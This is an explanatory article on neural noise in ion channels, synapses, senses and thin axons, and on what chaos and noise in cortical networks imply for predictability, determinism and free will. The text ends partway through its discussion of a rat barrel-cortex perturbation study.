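# Neural noise, the predictability of the brain, and determinism

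## What do "random", "unpredictable" and "undetermined" mean?

Neural noise is variation in the activity of nerve cells that the signal they carry does not explain. If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture a hundred times, a cell in its visual system will respond somewhat differently each time. The brain also has many feedback loops, in which the output of a group of cells returns to it as input, and these loops can amplify small disturbances. Some people infer from these facts that nobody could predict what a brain will do, even in principle. Some go further and infer that the laws of nature do not fully determine the future, or that this indeterminacy is what gives people free will.

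Whether any of these inferences works depends on the meanings of "random", "unpredictable" and "undetermined", which people treat as near synonyms when they describe something like a coin toss. But an event can be settled in advance and still be impossible to forecast. It can also be easy to forecast a quantity when nothing settles in advance the individual events that make it up.

### Determinism

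Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Indeterminism is the thesis that the same complete state and laws allow more than one future. The classic picture of determinism comes from the French mathematician Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that can carry out any calculation. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace took chance to be a name for ignorance. He held that the path of an air molecule is as certain as a planet's orbit, and that people just know less about the molecule.

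This picture describes determinism by what somebody could know, and later philosophers have mostly preferred to leave the knower out. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, compares time to a garden of forking paths. A person deciding whether to confess or go on lying seems to stand at a fork. If determinism is true, the fork is an illusion, because each moment has "exactly one physically possible future", meaning one continuation that is consistent with the laws of nature and with how things are at that moment. Van Inwagen also imagines God putting the world back exactly as it was at noon on 11 March 1893 and letting it run again. Under determinism, everything would happen again in every detail, including the two world wars and the assassination of Kennedy. If anything came out differently, determinism would be false.

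The definition refers to the complete state of the world because the state of one part may not fix what happens there later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star catches her eye. A month earlier, the light that would reach her was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time did not fix what she would do. Similarly, sights and sounds keep reaching a brain from outside, so even in a deterministic world its state at noon does not by itself fix its state at one o'clock. The later state is fixed only by the brain together with everything that can reach it in the meantime.

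Determinism is also a strict thesis, which a single exception would refute. The same entry describes a world where particles appear spontaneously once in a thousand years and everything else is determined. Determinism is false there, but it is hard to see why anyone would feel freer for it. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) uses "near-determinism" for views on which the strict thesis fails but something close to it holds for brains and bodies. The paper rejects near-determinism too, on grounds drawn from physics. An indeterministic world can still have laws, because laws may be probabilistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* distinguishes such laws, which fix how likely each outcome is without fixing which one occurs, from deterministic ones.

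Philosophers disagree about how to word the definition of determinism. The standard version says that a complete statement of the facts at one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, logically entails every truth about what happens afterwards. Steward (2021), in *What Is Determinism?*, objects that entailment is a relation between statements, whereas people worry that the past might force the future to happen. Steward would define determinism by natural necessity instead. The dispute matters for some arguments about free will, but "fixes" can mean either when the question is what noise in the brain can show.

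### Predictability

A system is predictable for a given predictor, over a given period, if that predictor can work out what the system will do, to a stated accuracy, with the information and computing power it has. Changing any of these terms may change whether the system is predictable. So the claim that something is "unpredictable in principle" has no definite meaning unless it is clear which predictors it covers. They might be scientists with today's instruments, any machine that engineers could ever build, or Laplace's intelligence, which has no limits.

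The definition of determinism includes no such terms. The philosopher Karl Popper nevertheless defined determinism by predictability, and Laplace's wording lends itself to this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it, stating that where the predictors are human beings or other finite agents, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all". Four cases support this strong claim.

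An eclipse of the Sun is both predictable and, for practical purposes, determined. An astronomer who knows the positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon can compute the track of the Moon's shadow decades ahead. Laplace's own main example was a comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on it and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so within a few weeks of that date. But an astronomer could not usefully forecast an eclipse several hundred million years away, because tiny errors in the positions measured today would have grown too large, though the motions would be just as determined.

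A pseudo-random number generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long string of numbers by a fixed rule. Its output is determined, but unpredictable to an observer who does not know the seed. For example, the rule might be to multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. The seed 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, through every number from 0 to 15 before returning to 7. Suppose an observer sees only whether each number is below 8. Starting with the seed, the output is low, low, low, high, high, high, low, high. An observer who knows the seed can predict every later term, while one who does not has to guess, but could soon find the seed by trying all sixteen possibilities. Generators for cryptography have so many possible seeds that no existing computer could try them all. A predictor with unlimited computing power could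 try them all and, after seeing enough of the output, predict the rest.

Radium is the opposite case. Each atom of its common form eventually breaks down and emits a particle, and on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes when. Yet the decay rate of a large lump is very steady. In one gram, about 37 billion atoms decay every second. When events are independent, their number typically varies by about its square root, which here is some 190,000, or five parts in a million. A physicist who has counted decays for an hour can therefore forecast the total for the next second to within about a thousandth of one per cent, without being able to identify any of the atoms that will decay.

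The forecast for the lump cannot be used to predict when a single atom will decay. Half of any sample of this radium decays in about 1,600 years, so a particular atom has roughly a 1 in 2,300 chance of decaying within the next year, however long it has already lasted. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no predictor, not even Laplace's intelligence, can improve on that figure from the state of the world beforehand, because there is no further fact to know. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, thought of an atom as having such a chance "quite regardless of what anyone may believe about it". But quantum mechanics also has deterministic interpretations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) points out. On some of these, an unobserved property called a hidden variable fixes the moment of decay,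 much as the seed fixes the number generator's output.

People call both the generator and the atom "random". *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a feature of the process behind an event. A coin placed heads up shows the same face as one that landed heads after a toss, but only the tossed coin got there by chance. Mathematicians more often call a sequence random, meaning that it lacks a pattern. A sequence can look patternless without being so. Khrennikov (2015), in *Randomness*, gives 258 zeros and ones that would pass for a record of coin tosses but are the opening digits of pi in binary, which a short program can produce. Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, propose that randomness is unpredictability with respect to a chosen theory and a chosen measurement. By that standard, the generator's output can be random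 for one observer and not for another.

Scientists who want to avoid taking a position on determinism often write "stochastic". A stochastic description uses probabilities, whether or not the underlying process is deterministic. Even a very accurate stochastic model of a nerve cell therefore leaves open whether anything undetermined happens in the cell.

### Nerve cells and their noise

A nerve cell, or neuron, signals by electricity and chemistry. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside. Other cells connect to it at junctions called synapses, and each signal that arrives there briefly raises or lowers its voltage. If enough increases come close together, the voltage reaches a threshold. Masquelier (2013), in *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, cites an estimate that this takes about 50 at once. At the threshold, channels in the cell's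 outer membrane open, electrically charged atoms flow in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so an input just over the threshold produces much the same spike as one well over it, while an input just under it produces none. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to further synapses, where it can trigger the release of small packets of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter drifts across a narrow gap, binds to the next cell and briefly raises or lowers that cell's voltage.

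Suppose a neuroscientist shows an animal the same picture three times and counts 12 spikes from a cell, then 7, then 15. Variation that the picture cannot explain is called neural noise, whatever its cause. Part of it may be intrinsic noise, which arises from chance molecular events in the nerve cells themselves, such as a channel opening or a synapse failing to release its packet of neurotransmitter. Part may come from a hidden variable in the everyday sense, an unmeasured cause such as attention or a small movement that makes a lawful response look random. A repeated trial is only a weak version of van Inwagen's replay of history, because the experimenter can restore the picture but not the animal's alertness, the direction of its gaze or the activity of all its other cells.

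For this reason Masquelier calls noise "a relative concept". It measures how far a cell departs from the job the experimenter assumes it has. For example, cells in the first visual area of the cortex can take part in mental imagery while the eyes are closed. An experimenter who assumed that these cells respond only to what is in front of the animal would mistake a lot of this activity for noise. Masquelier prefers the term "unexplained variability", and suspects that most of it in sensory systems comes from causes nobody has controlled for. How much of it does is disputed, and random-looking spikes can't settle this, because a deterministic system can produce them too. *Cortical Variability and Challenges for Modeling Approaches* describes essentially deterministic model networks in which excitation and inhibition balance, and which can produce spikes with the statistics of a random process.

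Intrinsic noise does not by itself imply indeterminism. The molecules in a warm cell constantly collide, and Laplace would have considered their collisions as determined as the orbits of the planets. Showing that something undetermined underlies them would take an argument from physics.

### Free will, and three separate questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. Free-will scepticism is the view that human beings do not have free will. Sceptics are a minority among philosophers, according to the summary *free will skepticism* on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They need not be determinists,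 since some hold that free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true.

Arguments from neural noise to free will tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the brain is unpredictable. The answer depends on the predictor, and once that is specified, the evidence comes from neuroscience and from the mathematics of how small errors grow. The second is whether the laws of nature are indeterministic, which is a question for physics and its interpretation, where brains have no special status. The third is whether the answer to either question bears on free will. No measurement can settle this, because it depends on what sort of control free will is.

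Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Even if only one future were possible, a brain could be as hard to predict as a cryptographic number generator. A brain built on undetermined events could also behave as steadily as a gram of radium decays. A libertarian about free will who showed that brains are unpredictable and that the laws of nature are indeterministic would still have to explain how an undetermined event in a person's brain could be that person's choice.

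## Where does randomness enter nerve cells?

Intrinsic noise starts with the proteins that open pores in a nerve cell's membrane and those that release its neurotransmitter. These proteins are so small that collisions with surrounding molecules can change their shape. Sensory signals also vary, because a faint light or smell may consist of only a handful of photons or molecules.

### Ion channels

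An ion channel is a protein in the cell's membrane with a pore that can open and close. Ions (electrically charged atoms) of a particular kind flow through the pore only when it is open. By about 1970 physiologists knew how currents of sodium and potassium ions produce a spike, but they could measure only the sum of the currents through a great many channels. Neher (1991), in *Ion Channels for Communication Between and Within Cells*, recalls that the molecular mechanisms were then an open question.

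The physicist Erwin Neher and the physiologist Bert Sakmann measured the current through single channels with a device called the patch clamp. They pressed the tip of a very fine glass pipette, filled with salt solution, against the membrane of a living cell and applied slight suction to seal the glass to the membrane. With luck, the patch under the tip contains just one channel, and every ion that passes through it ends up in the pipette, where an amplifier registers the current. Physics Today's *Neher and Sakmann Win Physiology Nobel for Cell Membrane Studies* dates the first such recording of a channel opening and closing to 1976, in frog muscle. The currents are about a picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere) and last 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to The Scientist's *First Patch Clamp, circa 1974*. A picoampere is roughly six million ions a second, so one protein that changes shape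 for 10 milliseconds lets through about 60,000 ions.

In these recordings the current jumps at irregular times between two levels, one for open and one for closed. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, stresses that the voltage across the membrane, or for some channels a neurotransmitter or hormone, sets only the probability that a channel is open. Researchers have found no regularity in the timing of the switching and have failed to explain it as deterministic chaos, in which very small differences grow exponentially. Because the switching also changes markedly with temperature, Braun concludes that it probably comes from Brownian motion, the thermal jostling of molecules. Most chemical processes depend on temperature, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the usual physical explanation. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis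 of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, also describe the switching as driven by thermal agitation, like any other molecular reaction.

Braun simulated a channel in two ways to show what the randomness contributes. Both versions used the same opening rate α and closing rate β, which depend on the voltage and together give the probability of being open, α/(α + β). In the first, the program compared random numbers with these rates every 0.1 milliseconds to determine whether the channel switched. The channel opened at irregular times, as in real recordings, and the share of each 60-millisecond run it spent open varied around the expected value. In the second, the program calculated the switching times directly from the rates. The channel then opened and closed at regular intervals and was open for exactly the expected share of the time. According to Braun, nobody has ever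 observed a real channel doing this, even approximately.

The comparison rules out a channel that opens and closes at regular intervals. Braun also treats it as evidence against determinism, but molecular collisions that follow deterministic laws could produce the same irregular switching. If Braun's program generated its random numbers from a seed, as most programs do, the simulation that resembles real channels was itself deterministic.

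How much channel noise matters to a cell depends on how many channels it has. Suppose that a patch of membrane contains N channels of one kind, and that each is open with probability p, independently of the others. The number open at any moment is then like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Its average is pN. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives

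relative fluctuation = √((1 − p)/(pN))

With p = 0.5, the fluctuation is 10% for 100 channels and 1% for 10,000, so it takes a hundred times as many channels to make the current ten times steadier. A lower p increases the fluctuation, to about 10% if each of the 10,000 channels is open only 1% of the time. Chen, Yu and Qin (2007) give the same formula in *Detection of subthreshold pulses in neurons with channel noise* and note that it assumes a fixed voltage. In a working cell, the voltage changes as channels open, which changes p. Real channels are also not always independent. *ATP-Sensitive Potassium Channels Exhibit Variance in the Number of Open Channels* describes a type of potassium channel for which the number open varies less than the formula predicts.

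Channel noise usually has a small effect on the voltage in the main body of a cell. O'Donnell and van Rossum cite measurements on cultured cells from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in which channel noise moved the voltage by less than 0.3 millivolts. A typical neuron's voltage has to rise about 15 millivolts from rest to reach the threshold for a spike. But they also cite an experiment on cultured hippocampal cells in which the chance opening of a few channels set off a spike.

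The effect of noise depends largely on how close a cell is to its threshold. Braun added noise of slowly increasing strength to a model neuron. When the neuron rested at −61 millivolts, the noise only made its voltage fluctuate slightly. At −53 millivolts, the same noise first brought out a rhythmic rise and fall in the voltage and then, as it grew stronger, triggered occasional spikes.

Some electroreceptors in sharks seem to work in this second way all the time. These cells are in organs called the ampullae of Lorenzini, and sharks use them to navigate and find prey. On Braun's account, the voltage in such a receptor oscillates steadily, and its peaks come so close to the threshold that small random fluctuations determine whether a spike occurs. The evidence is that the intervals between spikes cluster around whole-number multiples of a basic period, as they would if the rhythm kept going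 but some beats produced no spike. A very weak electrical stimulus shifts the voltage slightly and changes the proportion of beats that produce a spike, so the receptor can signal stimuli that would not trigger a spike by themselves. The receptors return to this sensitive state even after a strong disturbance, and nobody knows how. The skipped beats are good evidence that something irregular happens near the threshold, but attributing it to channel noise relies on models.

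### Synapses

When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows into the end of the axon and binds to a sensor protein. This helps a vesicle, a packet of several thousand neurotransmitter molecules, fuse with the outer membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes the fusion as thermally driven. Even when a vesicle is ready, the proteins that join the two membranes may or may not change shape when the calcium arrives. Identical spikes therefore release a vesicle only some of the time. Vesicles also occasionally fuse without a spike, which neuroscientists call spontaneous release.

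To measure this, experimenters trigger spikes in one cell and record the voltage of another cell that it connects to. Some spikes produce no response, while others produce responses of roughly one, two or three times a basic size. The quantal model, which dates from the 1950s, describes such a record with three numbers: the number n of sites that can release a vesicle, the probability p that a site releases one, and the size q of the response to a single vesicle. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) gives the average response as npq and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) as np(1 − p)q². The relative fluctuation is then √((1 − p)/(pn)), the same formula as for ion channels, but with release sites in place of channels. A connection between two cells often has only a few release sites, while a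 patch of membrane may have thousands of channels.

The release probability is also low. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a probability of about 50% for synapses between certain large cells in layer 5 of the cortex, measured in slices of tissue kept alive in a dish. The estimate for the same cells in a living brain is about 10%. Release depends on the concentration of calcium around the cells, which experimenters commonly set higher in the dish than it is in the animal.

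One cell usually contacts another in several places. The piece of rat cortex that Nolte and colleagues simulated has about 36 million synapses in 8 million connections, an average of between four and five per connection. If a connection has five independent contacts and each releases a vesicle half the time, all five fail for about 3% of spikes (0.5⁵). If each releases a vesicle only 10% of the time, all five fail for about 59% of spikes (0.9⁵), so most spikes would have no effect on the receiving cell. By the formula, the response fluctuates by about 45% of its average when the release probability is 50%, and by about 134% when it is 10%.

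In the simulation, synapses were the largest source of noise. Nolte and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting state with different random numbers. With only synaptic noise switched on, the voltages in different runs diverged about as fast as with every source switched on, but with only channel noise they diverged much more slowly. The team estimated that any other source would have to move a cell's voltage by more than about 1 millivolt to make a difference, compared with the 0.3 millivolts measured for channels. However, only 1,137 of the 31,346 model cells had channels that switched at random, so the simulation left out most channel noise.

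It can also be hard to tell where the variation at a synapse begins. Braun shows recordings from a slice of rat brain in which one cell apparently drove another. The second cell produced a spike after the first fired a burst of three or four spikes, but not after a burst of two. Someone who knew only that a burst had arrived might attribute the failure to the synapse, when the variation was already present in the number of spikes.

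Some synapses are much more reliable. *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* reports measurements in living animals of the synapses of cones, the eye's receptor cells for daylight. Their output varied ten times less than it would if they released each vesicle independently of the others at a steady average rate. One possible explanation is that a cone releases several vesicles together. Another, first suggested for the receptor cells that work in dim light, is that some mechanism evens out the intervals between releases.

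### Light and molecules at the senses

Some variation exists before any nerve cell responds. A steady lamp emits photons at irregular moments, so the number that reach a receptor cell in a tenth of a second varies. *From Rough to Precise*, a paper on controlling robot arms, follows standard practice in treating this as Poisson noise, the variation in the count of events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. Poisson noise is the extreme case of the formula for channels, where N is enormous, p is tiny and their product, the average count, is modest. As with the radium decays, the count typically varies by about its square root, which is 1% of an average of 10,000 photons but 50% of an average of four. When the average is four, there is about a 2% chance that no photons arrive. The same arithmetic applies to a faint smell, if odour molecules drift to a receptor cell one by one.

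Physiologists can measure the random variation in photon absorption by giving a cell many identical dim flashes and counting how often it does not respond, because the Poisson formula relates the share of flashes without a response to the average number of photons absorbed. This variation hardly matters in daylight, but in near darkness it limits what an animal can see, however good its eyes are.

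This variation counts as neural noise if the signal is defined as the brightness of the lamp, but not if it is defined as the photons that arrived. Either way, it is not intrinsic noise, because it starts outside the nerve cells.

### Small cells and thin fibres

O'Donnell and van Rossum calculate that halving a cell's membrane area doubles the variance of its voltage. The smaller cell has half as many channels, which halves the variance of the total current. But the current through each channel changes the voltage twice as much, which alone would multiply the variance of the voltage by four.

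In simulations of squid nerve membrane, spikes that arose by chance became exponentially rarer as the membrane's area increased, and above about 400 square micrometres there were almost none. At the simulated densities, a patch of that size has 24,000 sodium channels and 7,200 potassium channels. Potassium channels caused more of the chance spikes than sodium channels did, although sodium drives the voltage up in a spike. When several potassium channels happen to close at once, the voltage rises a little, which can be enough to open the sodium channels.

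Axons can be thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre, which makes them difficult to record from. Faisal and Laughlin (2007) therefore simulated them in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, with channels modelled on those of rodents and squid. Below a diameter of half a micrometre, one open channel's resistance is within a factor of ten of the resting axon's, so a single channel can noticeably change the voltage. The front edge of a travelling spike also depends on a small number of sodium channels. Faisal and Laughlin repeated each run from identical conditions, so that only the random switching of the channels differed.

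Spike timing in an axon 0.2 micrometres across, about the average for a large class of fibres in the cerebellum, varied by 0.38 milliseconds where the spike started and by about 0.6 milliseconds after it had travelled two millimetres. About once a second, an extra spike appeared without a stimulus. In some runs, a spike jumped several hundred micrometres ahead to a place where a few sodium channels had already opened by chance. Fewer than 1% of spikes died out on the way, because many sodium channels would have to fail to open at the same time.

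Chance spikes become so frequent that communication breaks down in axons below about 0.1 micrometres and cell bodies below about 3 micrometres. The smallest axons and cell bodies found across many species are close to these limits, which suggests that noise has restricted how small nerve cells can be. Faisal and Laughlin found that axons thicker than half a micrometre are reliable. This fits with *Information Transmission in Cercal Giant Interneurons Is Unaffected by Axonal Conduction Noise*, a study of unusually thick nerve fibres that insects use to detect air currents.

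Some of what experimenters measure as synaptic noise may come from thin axons. In *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2014) found in simulations that channel noise changes the height and width of a spike as it travels, which affects how much calcium enters at the synapse. They calculate that in axons 0.2 micrometres wide, this effect alone could explain half the variability of responses at synapses in the cerebellum. If they are right, the usual division between channel noise and synaptic noise attributes too much of the variability to synapses.

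### Energy costs and possible uses

Since the synapses of cones are so steady, it is puzzling that synapses in the cortex fail so often. One explanation is that reliability takes energy. A synapse responds more consistently if it has more vesicles ready for release or lets in more calcium, but the cell then needs more energy to recycle the vesicles and pump the calcium out.

Malkin and colleagues tested whether synapses are about as precise as their energy supply allows. They used five published sets of recordings from the visual cortex and the hippocampus, which give the average and variance of each synapse's response before and after a lasting or temporary change in its strength. In the model they chose, pumping calcium uses the most energy and maintaining vesicles uses less. Precision (one divided by the variance) increases with the fifth power of energy, so doubling a synapse's energy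 would make it 32 times as precise. The model predicted the variance after the change better than a rule that kept each synapse's energy constant or one that kept the variance proportional to the average.

Nobody measured energy in these experiments, however, so Malkin and colleagues inferred it, in arbitrary units, from the averages and variances of the responses. The fifth power depends on the formulas they chose for energy use. Their prediction of the later variance is stronger evidence, because they did not use that variance to fit the rule for how energy changes. Taken literally, the fifth-power law also suggests that noise is a poor way to save energy, since a synapse could halve its variance by using only about 15% more energy.

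In *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, Stone (2026) builds on this work to argue that synapses transmit as much information as possible per unit of energy, rather than per second. The data come from earlier experiments by Harris and colleagues, who set the strength of synapses on the route from the eye to the cortex to values from a tenth to twelve times their natural strength. Stronger synapses transmitted more information per second. Information per unit of energy was highest at the natural strength, and fell to 73% of its peak at three times that strength and 35% at twelve times. This experiment supports the energy explanation better than Stone's theory does. Stone's curve accounts for about 77% of the variation in the data without any parameters fitted to them, but Stone assumes both the peak at natural strength and the fifth-power law.

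Other researchers think the noise is useful in itself. Suppose a shape in the dark has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a bag. A noisy network could represent this by switching between two patterns of activity and spending 70% of its time in the one that stands for the cat. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026), which proposes computer chips that exploit the noise of their own components, cites increasing evidence that the brain draws inferences by this kind of sampling. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* suggests more cautiously that noise may help animals explore, much as it can stop a learning algorithm from settling too early on a mediocre solution. The fact that an algorithm benefits from noise does not show that synapses are noisy for that reason, but the two explanations can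 both be true. Malkin and colleagues point to theoretical work in which synapses that make the best use of limited energy end up with noise levels that also suit probabilistic learning.

Chen and colleagues simulated a neuron that received pulses too weak to make it fire on their own, and found that channel noise carried some of them over the threshold. The responses were easiest to tell from chance spikes when the membrane area was about 400 square micrometres. With much less membrane, chance spikes obscured the signal, and with much more, the noise was too weak to help. A single neuron still made too many errors to be very useful, but a few dozen together could detect the pulses perfectly.

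Braun suggests that noise is also useful in waking and sleeping. In simulations, a network of neurons that has begun to fire in step does not automatically stop when the earlier conditions return. Something has to disturb it. Noise can do this, but so could a deterministic disturbance, such as an alarm clock waking a sleeper.

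## Does noise average out or grow as signals pass through the brain?

A cell in the cortex receives signals from thousands of other cells, many of them through synapses that fail more often than they work. This noise might average out, because so many cells take part in anything the brain does that their random deviations should largely cancel. But it might instead grow, because cortical cells also connect back to one another, directly or through a few intermediate cells, so a disturbance in one cell can spread, return and get larger.

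The argument that noise averages out is the same one that explains why a lump of radium decays at a predictable rate even though each atom decays at random. Suppose a cell fires five spikes a second on average, at random moments. In a tenth of a second it produces half a spike on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its count is a poor guide to its average rate. Ten thousand such cells together produce about 5,000 spikes in the same time, with a standard deviation of about 71, or 1.4%.

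This works only if the cells vary independently. If the counts of any two cells have a correlation of r, the total for M cells has

relative fluctuation ≈ 1.4 × √(1/M + r)

When r is zero, having 100 times as many cells makes the total ten times steadier. When r is 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a single pair of cells, the total for 10,000 cells fluctuates by 14%, and adding more cells hardly helps. Averaging removes each cell's independent noise but leaves the noise that cells share. Feedback can turn independent noise into shared noise, because one cell's chance spike affects many others.

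### Balanced networks

Cortical neurons fire at irregular intervals, as if at random. *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme, 2013) explains why this is puzzling. A cortical neuron typically has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so if averaging were all that happened, the sum of its inputs would be nearly constant and the neuron would fire regularly.

Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky proposed a solution in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996). Spikes from excitatory cells raise the voltage of the cells they connect to, and spikes from inhibitory cells lower it. Suppose that in a short interval a neuron receives about 100 excitatory inputs and about 100 inhibitory ones of the same size, and that it fires if excitation exceeds inhibition by 20. Each total typically varies by its square root, 10. The averages cancel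 but the fluctuations combine, so the difference between the totals varies around zero by about 14 (√200). The neuron therefore stays somewhat below its threshold most of the time and fires when excitation happens to exceed inhibition by enough. Without inhibition, it would receive 100 ± 10 excitatory inputs, about five times what it needs, and would fire steadily.

Such a network stays balanced without being tuned. If the excitatory cells become more active, they also drive the inhibitory cells harder, and these bring the activity back down. In the model, the balance emerges as long as each cell connects to only a small share of the others and the synapses are fairly strong.

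The same model is strongly chaotic, even when its external input is constant. Its cells fire irregularly, although nothing in the model is random once it is running. Each cell is either "on" or "off", so the smallest possible disturbance is to flip one cell. According to Jahnke and colleagues, the disturbed network then diverges from the undisturbed one faster than exponentially.

In *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* (1998), a longer account of the model, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky show that inhibitory feedback stabilises the network's average activity and lets it follow a changing input faster than a single cell could. The correlations between cells also weaken as the network grows, and vanish in the limit of infinite size. Both expectations are therefore right in this model, because the pattern of individual spikes is extremely sensitive to disturbance while the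 average is steady. This result doesn't establish whether a real brain is large enough, and its correlations weak enough, to come close to that limit.

### The prediction horizon

Chaos limits prediction in a way that a short calculation makes clear. Imagine two copies of a network that start in almost the same state. If the network is chaotic, the difference d between them grows on average as

d(t) = d₀e^(kt)

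where d₀ is the difference at the start and k is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the largest Lyapunov exponent. If k is negative, the copies become more alike. If it is positive, the difference grows until the copies are no more similar than two states picked at random, and then it levels off.

Now let one copy be the real network and the other a predictor's model of it, so that d₀ is the error in the predictor's measurements. Let D be the difference at which the forecast fails. Setting d(T) equal to D and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

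T = (1/k) ln(D/d₀)

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so reducing that error extends the forecast very little. For illustration, suppose the growth time 1/k is 20 milliseconds and the forecast fails once voltages are wrong by 5 millivolts. If a predictor starts with errors of 0.005 millivolts, the ratio D/d₀ is 1,000 and the horizon is 20 × ln 1,000, or 138 milliseconds. Measurements ten times more accurate add 46 milliseconds, and measurements a million times more accurate add 276. To forecast one second, the predictor would need a starting error of about 10⁻²¹ millivolts, far less than the change in voltage when a single ion enters a cell.

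If the network were deterministic, a predictor with exact data, such as Laplace's intelligence, could predict its activity arbitrarily far ahead, so chaos by itself is not evidence of indeterminism. But if intrinsic noise keeps making synapses fail at random after the measurement, the predictor would need to know which synapses will fail as well as the exact value of every voltage.

### Networks that resist small disturbances

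Both chaotic and non-chaotic networks can produce irregular spikes, so irregular spiking does not show that a network is chaotic. Jahnke and colleagues analysed networks in which every connection is inhibitory and acts almost instantly. They proved that small disturbances do not grow in these networks, although the cells fire just as irregularly as in a chaotic network.

The proof compares two copies of the network in which the same spikes occur in the same order but at slightly different times. When an inhibitory spike arrives, the receiving cell's timing error becomes a weighted average of its own previous error and the sender's. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers being averaged, so no error ever exceeds the largest error at the start. Over time the errors even out. The network eventually settles into a repeating cycle, but usually only after a very long period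 of irregular activity.

Chaos returned when Jahnke and colleagues made the synapses slow enough or replaced enough of the inhibitory connections with excitatory ones. About 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, so the stable networks are not good models of the cortex. But they show that we can't infer how long the prediction horizon is from the irregularity of cortical spikes.

A network can also be stable against small disturbances but very sensitive to slightly larger ones. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated inhibitory networks of up to 100,000 cells. Very small changes in the cells' voltages died away, but when they suppressed just one spike, the network's state diverged exponentially from its original course. With 1,000 inputs per cell and ten spikes a second, the growth time was about a tenth of a millisecond. The total number of spikes hardly changed,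 because the cells that missed the inhibition fired a little early, their spikes inhibited others, and one extra spike eventually made up for the missing one.

Monteforte and Wolf describe the possible histories of the network as narrow, tangled tubes. A disturbance fades if the network stays inside its tube, but otherwise the network takes a different course. The tubes are narrower in larger networks, and quadrupling the number of cells halves the radius. A single synaptic failure sometimes pushes the network out of its tube, with a probability that depends on how fast the cells fire but not on how many there are. Synapses in a living cortex probably fail most of the time, so the cortex would not stay in one tube for long.

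Stability also depends on details of the individual cells. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) used model neurons whose spikes build up gradually instead of starting the instant the voltage reaches a threshold. Networks of these neurons were robustly chaotic. The chaos came from the wiring, since neither a single cell nor a network in which every cell connected to every other was chaotic.

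Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built a model neuron in which they could adjust how abruptly a spike begins. A neuron is unstable once it has started the upswing towards a spike, and an input that arrives then can have a large effect. With a slow upswing, many cells are in this state at any moment, and small disturbances grow almost all the time. With a fast upswing, each cell is more unstable, but so briefly that inputs rarely arrive during that time. The network is then nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos that start in a few cells. A still faster upswing made the networks completely stable, except where excitatory connections were strong enough to keep them chaotic at any speed. The spike statistics stayed almost the same throughout.

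Engelken and colleagues call this intermittent state sparse chaos, and argue that real cortical cells start their spikes fast enough to be in it. If so, the horizon formula gives only an average. A forecast made at the start of a quiet period would stay accurate much longer than one made just before a burst.

### One extra spike in a living brain

Models can be chaotic or stable depending on choices that are hard to check, so it is important to measure how a real cortex responds to a small disturbance. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the barrel cortex of living rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. They recorded voltages inside cells and used the recordings to estimate that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to.

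Many tiny effects can add up to a large one like this. For example, if a neuron contacts 1,400 others and raises each one's chance of firing by two percentage points, it causes 28 extra spikes on average. The effect would be hard to detect in any single target cell, but London and colleagues also recorded from outside nearby cells while triggering spikes in one neuron, and detected a rise in the local network's firing rate.

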